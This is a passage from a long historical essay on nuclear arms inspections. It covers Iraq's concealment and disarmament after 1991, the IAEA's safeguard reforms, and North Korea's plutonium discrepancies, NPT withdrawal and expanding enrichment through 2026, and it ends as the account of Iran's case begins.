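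Iraq still maintained that none of this was for weapons. On 22 September another team began searching for documents in Baghdad. The next day Iraqi officials took most of what it had found and kept it for about six hours. They later said they had used the time to catalog the reports and remove everything that came from the weapon design group. On the 24th the inspectors refused to give up a second set of papers, and Iraqi guards kept them in a car park for four days. Iraq complained to the Security Council in its *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (United Nations, 1991) that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff.

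Inspectors can use a staff list to learn how large a program is and whom to interview. Israel would also have wanted the list, since it had covertly set out to kill Iraqi nuclear scientists before 1981, so Iraq's complaint had some basis. The inspectors had still kept enough papers to prove that Al Atheer was a weapons site. Iraq called it a materials research center until 21 October, when it admitted that the site had also served the weapons program. The IAEA destroyed it the following spring. In all, the agency blew up more than 50,000 square meters of buildings and destroyed or disabled more than 1,900 pieces of equipment. By February 1994 it had removed all known weapon-usable material from the country.

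### Destruction without witnesses

In the summer of 1991, while it was hiding equipment from the inspectors, Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and most of the undeclared items that remained from its other programs. It did not tell the UN, and it destroyed many of the records too. Kamel had argued that Iraq should declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew about. "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already," he told Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist preparing the nuclear declaration. Tariq Aziz, then deputy prime minister, feared that an admission would give the Americans a pretext to attack. Both expected a short inspection. If inspectors found nothing, Iraq's false declaration that it had nothing would in a sense have become true.

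The plan was foolish because it destroyed the proof of disarmament along with the weapons. Iraq was also not fully committed to it. Immediately after the ceasefire, Saddam had ordered work on centrifuges to resume, according to Mahdi Obeidi, the scientist in charge of them, whom Pauly quotes. Even after Saddam gave that up, Kamel told a senior scientist to keep at least one full set of nuclear documents and some equipment. Obeidi had to disguise the laboratory at Rashdiya, so his team stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil, and built an exact replica without detectable traces of enriched uranium. At first he assumed that Saddam meant to restart the program one day. By 1993 he had concluded that the deceptions had become mostly a reaction to outside pressure, because inspectors had dismantled so much of the program.

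Years later, inspectors had to dig to find out what had happened to the buried equipment, as the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997) describes. At two sites south of Lake Tharthar, they recovered centrifuge and gas diffusion equipment in roughly the amounts that Iraq had declared. Most of it was wrecked, as Iraq had said, but many expensive corrosion-resistant valves were nearly new. At Tuwaitha they at first found much less than Iraq claimed to have buried there, but the Iraqis then widened the search and located many of the missing pieces. At a liquid nitrogen plant they found a few separator parts that Iraq had never declared. The Iraqis also produced a 62-page list of equipment handed to the Special Guard in early 1991, and the inspectors had seen about 70% of it. The list did not show what had become of the equipment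 from Al Atheer or from the centrifuge program.

This is probably about as well as anyone could do after the fact, which is why arms control treaties normally have inspectors present when a state destroys its weapons. Inspectors who watch the destruction can count the weapons, while those who arrive five years later can only compare the disposal site with the state's own list.

### Kamel's defection

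By late 1993 the strategy seemed to be working. Iraq had given the Action Team information about its foreign suppliers, and once the IAEA had checked it, the agency was prepared to accept that Iraq had met all the requirements for disclosing its nuclear past. In November, after refusing for two years, Iraq accepted long-term monitoring and expected the Council to lift sanctions. France and Russia favored easing them in return for partial compliance, but the United States and Britain wanted complete disarmament first.

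Kamel fled to Jordan on 7 August 1995 and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. He told them about the crash program of 1990, a secret purchasing network in Europe, and biological warheads for missiles. He also told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but this received far less attention. In Baghdad, Saddam's security staff worked out within a week which undeclared weapons programs he knew about. They packed boxes with documents, microfiches and centrifuge parts, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm, and on 18 August hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. Iraq claimed that Kamel had hidden everything without the government's knowledge.

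The scene at the farm was clumsily staged, but the documents were real, and the Survey Group concluded that Iraq appears to have cooperated from then on and given more complete information. The table draws on the IAEA's reports, Pauly and the Survey Group, and shows that each admission followed the discovery that made it unavoidable.

| What Iraq had hidden | Iraq's earlier account | What changed it | Admission |
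|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Left out of the April 1991 declaration | Photographs of the convoy and seized parts | July 1991 |
| Centrifuge plant at Al Furat | Left out | Evidence that inspectors presented | 1991 |
| Purpose of Al Atheer | A materials center | Documents from the September search | October 1991 |
| Extent of the centrifuge program | Limited research, located at Tuwaitha | Kamel's defection | August 1995 |
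| Crash program to divert reactor fuel | Not declared | Kamel's defection | August 1995 |
| Secret purchases by the intelligence service | It had played no part | Documents that inspectors presented | 1997 |

Iraqi officials acknowledged that the intelligence service had been involved in the purchases, but said its role was so small that they had forgotten about it.

American officials drew the wrong lesson from Kamel's defection. Dick Cheney, later vice president, cited it as a reminder that defectors often reveal more than inspectors do. This was true of the four years of inspections before Kamel left, but his defection also changed how Iraq behaved, and American intelligence analysts largely missed the change. They had just learned that Iraq had gone further than the UN suspected in loading biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, and they took this as evidence that Iraq might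 be hiding more. Their suspicion was wrong, though it was reasonable given that the IAEA had nearly accepted a seriously incomplete disclosure two years earlier.

### What the IAEA concluded in 1997

In October 1997 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had a "technically coherent picture" of Iraq's nuclear program, with no significant discrepancies from Iraq's final declaration. It had found no sign that Iraq had ever built a weapon or produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, or that Iraq could still produce a useful amount.

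Five questions about paperwork, contacts and motives remained open: Iraq's purchasing since the war, an offer of foreign help before it, Kamel's reasons for hiding things, a government committee that may not have existed, and a missing summary of what the program had achieved. Iraq produced the summary in 1998. It said it could offer nothing the agency could check about Kamel's motives or the committee.

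The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998) reports that the agency's monitoring group had carried out almost 1,500 inspections by August 1998, most of them without notice. The group had also sampled Iraq's rivers and lakes with instruments sensitive enough to detect radioactive isotopes from hospitals, and flown radiation detectors over suspect sites. But these methods could not rule out a few hidden centrifuge parts, copies of weapon designs, or design calculations on a computer. The agency had acknowledged this kind of limit in an earlier report that FAS reproduces, writing that finding "no indication" of prohibited activity is not the same as showing its "non-existence".

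Iraq's leaders found this distinction maddening. In a 1997 statement circulated by the IAEA, Iraqi officials pointed out that inspectors had already spent 5,057 person-days in the country, not counting routine monitoring. In a meeting recorded in 1998, Saddam complained that Iraq had completed 95% of the work in three years and might spend another ten on the remaining 5%. He told his colleagues there were no hidden weapons, "not even one screw".

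By then it was doubtful that a clean report would help Iraq. Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, had said in March 1997 that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq would face sanctions whether or not it accepted inspectors. On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with all but the most routine monitoring. UNSCOM and the IAEA pulled out their staff on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. No weapons inspectors worked in Iraq under the resolutions for nearly four years after that.

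### March 2003, and after

Inspectors returned in November 2002 under Resolution 1441, while an American army gathered in Kuwait. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and supply people to interview. The American case that Iraq had revived its nuclear program rested largely on aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges, and on reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents behind the Niger reports were forgeries and that the tubes were probably for rockets. He said the agency had seen nothing to suggest a revival of the program after three months of inspections.

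The invasion began less than two weeks later. By Time's count, 4,486 American troops and 318 from allied countries died in the war. A very large number of Iraqis also died.

The Survey Group then searched for the weapons, with more money and freedom than any earlier inspectors had. It confirmed what ElBaradei had told the Council. Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991, and the group found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. Iraq had not tried to buy uranium abroad since the Gulf War, and had not rebuilt its ability to process or enrich it. Its nuclear scientists had gradually moved to other work and lost much of their skill.

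The group found some support for suspicions about Saddam's intentions. He had tried to keep his nuclear scientists together, raised their pay in the late 1990s, and prevented them from leaving the country. Several of his closest associates assumed he would restart the program once sanctions ended. This evidence would have been a good argument for continuing to monitor Iraq, which the IAEA was already equipped to do, but it did not support the claim that Iraq had an active program in 2003.

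American intelligence agencies had been more accurate in 1991, when their photographs led inspectors to equipment they would otherwise have missed. In 2003 the agencies had no comparable evidence and had gone four years without inspectors in Iraq, so they relied on what they knew of Iraq's past conduct. Time summarized the CIA's own review, declassified in 2012, as finding that the agency believed Saddam was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before.

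### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) gives the best-known explanation of why Iraq was not believed after it disarmed. According to the paper, Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal when further admissions made the end of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept sanctions in place.

After Iraq made a false declaration in April 1991, it could correct the record only by showing that it had lied. Each correction led the inspectors to raise their estimate of how much it had hidden and how good it was at hiding. When Iraq eventually said, truthfully, that it had nothing left, the inspectors learned very little, because it would have said the same if it still had weapons. Only physical evidence could have distinguished the two cases, and Iraq had destroyed much of it.

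Even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, Iraqi officials behaved as though they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*. Many feared that a new disclosure, even an authorized one, would anger him. The Survey Group found two cases in which scientists had kept enrichment documents or equipment, apparently on their own initiative, because they expected the work to resume. An inspector who found such a cache would have been unlikely to conclude that the government was innocent.

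Iraq's attempts to comply could also look like concealment. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played the UN a recording as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons work. In it, one Iraqi officer told another to "remove" the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. A later Pentagon study, described in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, found that Powell had misread the exchange and that the Iraqis had been trying to clear away remnants of the old program so that inspectors would find nothing wrong.

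Pauly accepts most of this but thinks it puts too much of the blame on Iraq's internal disorder. He argues that a state will give up weapons under threat only if it believes the punishment will stop when it complies, and that the United States never gave Iraq reason to believe this. Saddam said as early as August 1991 that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange. The recordings and Albright's speech make Pauly's argument persuasive for the years from 1996. It is less persuasive for the first months, when Iraq lied before it had seen how the UN would treat an honest declaration. Pauly also concedes that his theory cannot explain why Saddam let the inspectors return in 2002, when he had less reason than ever to expect that it would help him.

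### Was Iran the audience?

Another account, which became popular after the invasion, holds that Saddam wanted people to believe he might still have weapons because he feared Iran, with which Iraq had fought a ruinous war from 1980 to 1988. On this account, the bluff was meant for Iran, but the United States believed it too. Saddam gave the idea some support after his capture, when he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran learning of Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. The CIA's Survey Group report also records him as saying that he would develop whatever weapons were needed to counter an Iranian threat.

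If deterring Iran had been Saddam's main aim, we would expect him to have left some doubt in place, but for most of the period he tried to remove it. In 1995 he handed over boxes of documents. From 1996 Iraq worked with the IAEA on a series of declarations meant to close the file, and in 2002 it searched for proof that it had disarmed. Pauly, who used recordings captured by American forces, finds no new evidence in them for the Iranian explanation. They contain a great deal of discussion about what the Americans and the UN already knew and whether the sanctions would ever end. Saddam may not have shared every thought with his advisers, but as a prisoner he also had reasons to prefer a story in which he had been cunning.

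Fear of Iran better explains Saddam's wish to keep his scientists, and it may have made him more willing to go without inspectors between 1998 and 2002. It does not explain why he and Kamel lied to the inspectors in 1991, which they did in the hope of getting rid of them quickly. Most of Iraq's later difficulty in being believed came from those lies.

### What the IAEA changed

For the IAEA, the important failure came before 1991, when it applied its rules correctly at Tuwaitha and still missed a weapons program. It therefore began changing the rules.

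The IAEA started with powers it already had on paper. In early 1992 its Board of Governors confirmed that the agency could use special inspections to look for undeclared material and could act on information from other governments, which in practice included satellite photographs and other intelligence. The Board also asked states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it, rather than shortly before they brought in nuclear material. Governments that supply intelligence have their own aims, and the Niger documents later showed how bad that intelligence can be, but the agency can protect itself by going to check the claims.

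Environmental sampling, the second change, came largely out of the work in Iraq. Enrichment plants shed microscopic particles that settle on walls, floors and clothing and are very hard to clean up completely. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles. A particle with 30% U-235 shows that somebody has enriched the uranium, even if the accounts don't record it. This is presumably why Obeidi's team even removed the topsoil at Rashdiya. From 1995 the agency routinely took such samples at places its inspectors already had the right to visit.

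Inspectors needed new legal authority to enter other places, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model agreement to provide it, the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts the protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including enrichment research that involves no nuclear material and factories that make parts such as centrifuge rotors. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there, and can visit other locations at 24 hours' notice to resolve a question.

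These rules would have made the Iraqi program of the 1980s much harder to hide. Inspectors at Tuwaitha could have walked into the buildings next door and taken samples. Tarmiya would have been harder to detect, because someone would first have had to suspect it. Once someone did, a day's notice would have given Iraq less time than it took to empty the barracks at Abu Ghraib.

The protocol still gives inspectors much weaker powers than they had in Iraq after 1991. The Security Council imposed those powers on a defeated country under sanctions, whereas a state can decline to sign the protocol, and several have. The agency did not believe that even its powers in Iraq guaranteed it would detect a small set of centrifuges or weapon design work done on a computer. North Korea was the first undefeated country where it tried the new methods, starting in 1992.

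## North Korea from 1992: a failed declaration and withdrawal from the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and had 18 months to agree safeguards with the IAEA, but the agreement did not come into force until 10 April 1992, more than six years later. On 4 May, North Korea submitted its initial report, which listed less than 100 grams of separated plutonium. Ten months later, after inspectors had concluded that there must be more, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty.

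### Plutonium that did not match its waste

The plutonium came from Yongbyon, a nuclear center about 90 km north of Pyongyang. North Korea had a small reactor there that could generate 5 megawatts of electricity, and a nearly finished reprocessing plant that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It said it had used the plant once, in 1990, to extract plutonium from damaged fuel rods. Engineers would usually build a pilot plant before a full-size one, and when Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, visited in May 1992, he asked whether North Korea had done so. Officials replied that it had gone straight to the full-size plant from an experiment in 1975–77 that yielded a few grams, according to Blix's April 1993 briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993).

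Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the plant's waste. Reprocessing dissolves spent fuel in acid and divides it into uranium, plutonium and a very radioactive liquid waste, which still contains a trace of plutonium. Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, and the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240. If North Korea had reprocessed only one batch of fuel, the plutonium it showed the inspectors and the trace in the waste should have had the same proportions of these isotopes, but the proportions differed.

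The plutonium's age also did not match the declaration. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so *t* years later the ratio of americium to the remaining plutonium-241 is 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1, or about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If all the plutonium had been separated in 1990, the ratio should have been roughly 10% in mid-1992. The analysts instead found several ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

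Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that don't match. There had to be other plutonium that matched the waste, and other waste that matched the plutonium. Both tests measure ratios, so neither could show how much plutonium was missing. Blix told the Council it might be grams or kilograms, and 8 kg is a significant quantity.

Inspectors could have answered that question from the missing waste, which was much harder to hide than the plutonium. Blix estimated that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. A significant quantity of plutonium metal would fit in a coffee mug, but at that rate producing it would leave about 1,600 cubic meters of waste, nearly two-thirds the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

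North Korea's explanation appears in a paper for the 1995 NPT conference, circulated by the United Nations (1995). North Korea blamed part of the discrepancy on an error in the agency's calculations, and part on scientists who had poured the solution from their early experiment into the waste tank in 1975. A few grams from that experiment might well explain the waste's odd composition, but they would not explain why the declared plutonium had several different ages.

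### The request for a special inspection

In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials briefly visit two places in Yongbyon that the agency suspected of holding waste. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other seemed to be a one-story building with some military equipment inside, but American satellite photographs taken during its construction showed a lower floor, since hidden by landscaping, that looked designed for nuclear waste. More photographs that fall showed another apparent waste site being covered with earth, with the road to it erased and trees and shrubs planted. Blix thought the site's layout closely resembled that of the waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq, which the agency knew well by then.

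Blix first asked for an informal visit, thinking North Korea might find it easier to accept. The minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, did not refuse, but his side said that taking samples would not be "normal". In January 1993 North Korea turned the visit down on the grounds that the sites were military and that the agency had learned about them from another country. The agency replied that its doubts had started with its own samples, and that a state cannot put a site off limits by placing military equipment on it.

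On 9 February Blix requested a special inspection, the first the agency had sought at an undeclared site. The Board of Governors viewed the photographs in closed session. On 25 February it adopted a resolution, without a vote, that called access to both sites "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month.

### The first notice

North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors, because the United States and South Korea had resumed their annual "Team Spirit" military exercise and North Korea was in a "state of semi-war". Two days later it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Its statement, which the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reprints, gave two reasons. It called the exercise a rehearsal for nuclear war, and it accused "some officials" in the IAEA of bias and of acting on intelligence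 that the United States had fabricated.

Much of the statement is bluster, but it contains a serious argument. North Korea was still formally at war with the United States, and it argued that an inspection based on American photographs would help an enemy study its military sites, and that if it opened one site, the Americans would ask for another. It said it had joined the treaty to remove a nuclear threat, but the threat had grown with each inspection. The fear of espionage had some basis. In 1999 American officials admitted that the United States had used the UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence. Blix offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate secrets as long as inspectors could take samples, but North Korea refused to discuss a special inspection on any terms.

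North Korea's notice of withdrawal had a legal weakness. Article X requires a withdrawing state to cite extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. North Korea cited one of many joint American and South Korean military exercises and the supposed partiality of inspectors, and Bunn and Timerbaev asked how either could qualify. The complaint about inspectors is the weaker reason, because if an inspector's doubts were grounds for leaving, any state could leave as soon as inspectors caught it breaking the treaty. However, Article X lets the withdrawing state itself decide whether such events have occurred.

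Blix also reminded North Korea that the treaty and the safeguards agreement would stay in force during the three-month notice period. North Korea admitted no inspectors to the disputed sites in that time. On 1 April, 51 days after the request for a special inspection, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council in the same resolution. China and Libya voted against. The Board acted much faster than it later did against Iran. On 11 May, with China abstaining, the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but threatened no penalty.

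The United States then opened direct talks, which North Korea had long wanted. On 11 June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal, one day before it would have taken effect. According to WISE, an antinuclear information service, the two sides interpreted the suspension differently. In the Western view, North Korea had never left the treaty and still owed the IAEA full inspections. North Korea held that it had left and was only delaying the effect of its departure while it talked to the Americans.

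### The fuel rods of 1994

North Korea claimed that its "unique" status obliged it to accept only enough inspection to show that it had diverted no nuclear material since February 1993, when regular inspections stopped. A letter circulated by the United Nations (1994) argued that the United States had accepted this in practice. The IAEA maintained that the safeguards agreement applied in full and that it "could not accept linkages" between its inspections and North Korea's talks with another country.

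Under North Korea's interpretation, inspectors could not investigate its past nuclear activity. In May 1994 it began unloading the reactor's core, about 8,000 fuel rods, which were the best remaining record of that activity. North Korea said that nearly all of the rods had been in the reactor since it started up in 1986. American intelligence suspected that North Korea had replaced much of the core during a long shutdown in 1989 and extracted plutonium from the old fuel.

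Inspectors could have checked North Korea's account by measuring the fuel rods. The longer a rod has been in the reactor, the more fission products it contains, but its position matters too, because more neutrons pass through the center of the core than the edge. The IAEA therefore wanted to set aside about 300 rods from known positions and measure them. Eight years of exposure would have supported North Korea's account, while five would have refuted it. North Korea refused, and unloaded the rods quickly without keeping a record of their positions that the agency could verify. By early June, Blix reported that the agency could no longer make this check.

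The inspectors were still able to count the 8,000 rods, but as with Iraq's buried equipment, a count of what was left could not establish what had happened earlier. North Korea had destroyed the evidence of that in a few weeks, while inspectors were at the site.

The Board suspended technical aid on 10 June, and three days later North Korea gave up its IAEA membership, which is separate from the NPT. The United States was preparing to propose sanctions, and the Pentagon had studied an air strike on Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and came back with a North Korean offer to freeze the program.

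### What the Agreed Framework froze

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea would shut down the small reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel factory, stop building two much larger reactors, and store the 8,000 rods in sealed cans instead of reprocessing them. IAEA inspectors would stay at Yongbyon to monitor compliance. In return, an American-led consortium would build two light-water reactors, a type less convenient for making weapons plutonium, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was running, North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

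The special inspection was put off because North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its 1992 declaration until the consortium had built a significant part of the reactors, just before the delivery of their key nuclear components. The IAEA had refused to accept this kind of linkage. The delay left the missing plutonium, which American intelligence thought might be enough for one or two bombs, unexamined for years. Critics called the deal a reward for breaking the treaty, and they had a point, since a state that had kept its promises would not have received free reactors.

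The bargain was still better than the alternatives. North Korea produced no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and inspectors on site confirmed this. It never finished the two larger reactors, which might have made enough plutonium for dozens of weapons a year. The rods in the cans held roughly 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, or more than three significant quantities.

Both sides fell behind on their promises. The reactors were years late, and workers poured the first concrete only in August 2002. IEER, an American research institute critical of nuclear weapons, also counts the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of December 2001 as an American violation in its *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, because the review named North Korea as a possible nuclear target. North Korea had been buying enrichment technology from the Pakistani network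 of Abdul Qadeer Khan. It had promised South Korea in 1992 not to have an enrichment plant, and the Agreed Framework committed it to carrying out that promise.

In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials about uranium enrichment. The Americans said the officials admitted to it, but North Korea later denied having done so. It is unclear how far the work had progressed. In 2007 American intelligence agencies became less confident that North Korea had been building a full-scale plant. But in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges, so the suspicion that it was pursuing enrichment was right in substance.

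The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November 2002. In December North Korea cut the seals at Yongbyon, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. They left on 31 December. The IAEA reported in January that it still could not verify that the 1992 declaration was correct and complete.

### One day's notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect "automatically and immediately", on the next day. *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that North Korea claimed to have completed all but the last day of its notice period in 1993 and did not need to give notice again. North Korea also promised in the announcement that "at this stage" it would use its nuclear plants only to generate electricity.

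North Korea's argument about notice is ingenious, but it should fail. Bunn and Rhinelander point out in *NPT Withdrawal* that the three months' notice gives the Security Council time to deal with a departure that may threaten peace. North Korea's method left the Council one day. If the argument were valid, any party could give notice once, suspend it the day before it took effect, and keep the right to leave at a day's notice indefinitely.

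Reviving the 1993 notice would also have meant relying on the reasons North Korea gave at the time, which were out of date by 2003. The United States had not held Team Spirit since 1993, and Blix had left the IAEA in 1997. North Korea offered new reasons, including President George W. Bush's description of it as part of an "axis of evil" and a fresh IAEA resolution, but new reasons suggest that it needed to give a new notice and wait another three months.

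In *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) argue that the right to leave is conditional, and the text of Article X supports them. But a condition has little effect unless someone enforces it, and only the Security Council could.

The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again on 12 February 2003, and this time no member voted against the referral, including China. The Council held closed consultations on 9 April, one day before three months had passed since North Korea's January announcement, but it did not issue even a statement of concern because China and Russia objected. The United States, whose troops took control of central Baghdad that day, was not pressing very hard.

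Accounts differ on when North Korea left the NPT, and on whether it left at all. North Korea says it left on 11 January 2003. BASIC (2018), a London research group, treats the January announcement as a new notice of withdrawal and gives the date as 11 April 2003, but adds that some parties have said they will not recognize the withdrawal. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, published by the European Society of International Law, puts North Korea on the same legal footing as Israel, India and Pakistan, which never joined.

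The other parties to the treaty have avoided deciding whether the withdrawal was valid. At their review conferences, the chair has kept North Korea's nameplate out of sight, without placing it on a table or officially removing it. The UN still lists 191 states as having joined, including North Korea. Avoiding the decision makes some sense, because accepting the withdrawal as valid would show other states how to leave, and nothing at Yongbyon would change if it were ruled invalid. In 2006 the Security Council acted without settling the question, demanding that North Korea "retract its announcement" of withdrawal and abandon its weapons. It used powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter that bind every UN member, whatever treaties it has left.

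### Six tests

North Korea reprocessed the 8,000 rods, and on 9 October 2006 it exploded its first nuclear device. The Security Council, which had been silent about the withdrawal, imposed sanctions within five days. China voted for the sanctions and for the main resolution after each later test.

| Nuclear test | Sanctions resolution | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718, 14 October 2006 | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods |
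| 25 May 2009 | 1874, 12 June 2009 | Nearly all arms exports; a panel of experts to monitor violations |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094, 7 March 2013 | Limits on banking and cash transfers |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270, 2 March 2016 | Inspection of all cargo; limits on coal and iron exports |
| 9 September 2016 | 2321, 30 November 2016 | An annual cap on coal exports |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375, 11 September 2017 | A ban on textile exports; a cap on refined oil imports |

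The last of these resolutions came in December 2017, after a long-range missile test. It cut refined oil imports to 500,000 barrels a year and told other countries to send North Korean workers home. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and Russia ended the panel of experts in 2024.

In talks in September 2005, North Korea promised to give up its weapons and return to the NPT, and from 2007 IAEA inspectors were back at Yongbyon to monitor another shutdown. North Korea expelled them in April 2009, a month before its second test, after the Council criticized a rocket launch, and no inspector has been there since. In February 2019 President Donald Trump and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, met in Hanoi to discuss dismantling Yongbyon in exchange for sanctions relief but left without a deal.

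### Yongbyon in 2026

The IAEA follows the program mainly through satellite images, and lately also through North Korea's own publicity. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* describes the agency's report of 28 August 2026. The agency compared state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un in June with satellite images of a building under construction, and identified the building as a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The photographs indicate centrifuges on both floors, and the plant could hold up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in steps. The agency also saw signs that an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had begun enriching uranium in January.

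In about six weeks, ending in late October, North Korea put up the outer shell of another extension, this time to the original Yongbyon plant. AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) says that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current director general, reported this to the Board on 18 November. Grossi added that the old 5-megawatt reactor was probably still running, and that a newer light-water reactor had been operating since April. Euronews (2026) reported that in the spring he had mentioned an estimate of "a few dozen warheads".

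From above, the agency can see that a plant has grown, but it can't measure how much uranium the plant has enriched or to what level. Its inspectors could detect a discrepancy in less than 100 grams of plutonium in 1992, but in 2026 the agency cannot estimate North Korea's weapons material to within several hundred kilograms.

North Korea no longer denies having a nuclear weapons program. In September 2026 the IAEA's General Conference resolved that North Korea cannot be a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, and told it to stop its nuclear activities. Leader Kim Jong-un's sister, Kim Yo-jong, accused the agency of double standards and said the country would never "mortgage" its security to Western tolerance, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea rejects IAEA resolution, vows to maintain nuclear force* (2026). The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*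 (2026) reports that Vice Foreign Minister Kim Son-gyong called that status "permanently fixed" in a speech at the UN later that month.

Other governments still refuse to accept this. Japan's ambassador to the IAEA noted that a record number of countries had backed a joint statement on North Korea at that spring's NPT review conference (Kaifu, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). China's position is becoming less clear. When Kim Jong Un met President Xi Jinping around the start of December, neither side publicly mentioned denuclearization. Asked whether China now accepted North Korea as a nuclear power, its embassy in Seoul pointed to the ambassador's earlier remarks that the NPT's authority "must be upheld" (Kim, 2026, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*).

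### Did leaving the treaty work?

Withdrawing from the treaty got North Korea's rulers what they seem to have wanted. They announced their withdrawal in 1993 and got direct talks with the United States, then oil and the promise of two reactors. They announced it again in 2003 and had a bomb less than four years later. Iraq let inspectors back in during the winter of 2002–03 and was invaded. Kim Son-gyong told the UN that there has been no war on the Korean peninsula because North Korea's deterrent is strong enough to prevent one.

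But nobody had invaded North Korea in the half century before its first test either, which suggests that something else was protecting it. Seoul, with about ten million people, is less than 60 km from the border and within range of North Korean artillery. A strike on Yongbyon would have been easy, but North Korea might have destroyed Seoul in retaliation. In May 1994 American commanders told President Bill Clinton to expect about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days of a war. Israel faced no comparable risk when it bombed Osirak in 1981.

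China's protection mattered more at the Security Council. China opposed the IAEA's finding in 1993 and helped to keep the Council silent in 2003. Most of North Korea's trade also passes through China. China did vote for sanctions once North Korea had tested a weapon, but by then they were too late to prevent one. Since 2024 North Korea has also had a mutual defense treaty with Russia. Analysts say in AsiaOne's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible' after UN atomic agency rebuke* (2026) that Russia's help has gone into overhauling North Korea's military.

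The second explanation is more convincing. Withdrawal gave North Korea no new material or knowledge, and it had already expelled the inspectors ten days earlier, when everyone agreed it was still a member. The second notice gave it a legal argument, which let governments that did not want a confrontation treat the matter as a dispute about dates. A state without a powerful ally or a nearby city it could threaten in retaliation could have made the same argument and still been bombed.

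North Korea also suffered greatly. It never got the two reactors, and it has lived under some of the strictest sanctions the UN has imposed. Its rulers evidently think the result was worth the hardship, though they have passed most of that hardship on to a population that had no say. Few governments could do that to their people for 20 years. Iran has threatened to leave the NPT as well, but when the IAEA began asking about its undeclared enrichment work in 2003, Iran stayed in the treaty and let the inspectors come.

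## Iran, 2002 to 2018: partial cooperation and delay

In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. The Natanz plant would have room for more than 50,000 centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Arak plant would make heavy water for a reactor that, like Israel's at Dimona, would run on natural uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, by then the IAEA's director general, asked about both sites in September, and Iran agreed to an October visit. The visit began four months late, on 21 February 2003, according to the first in a series of IAEA reports, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

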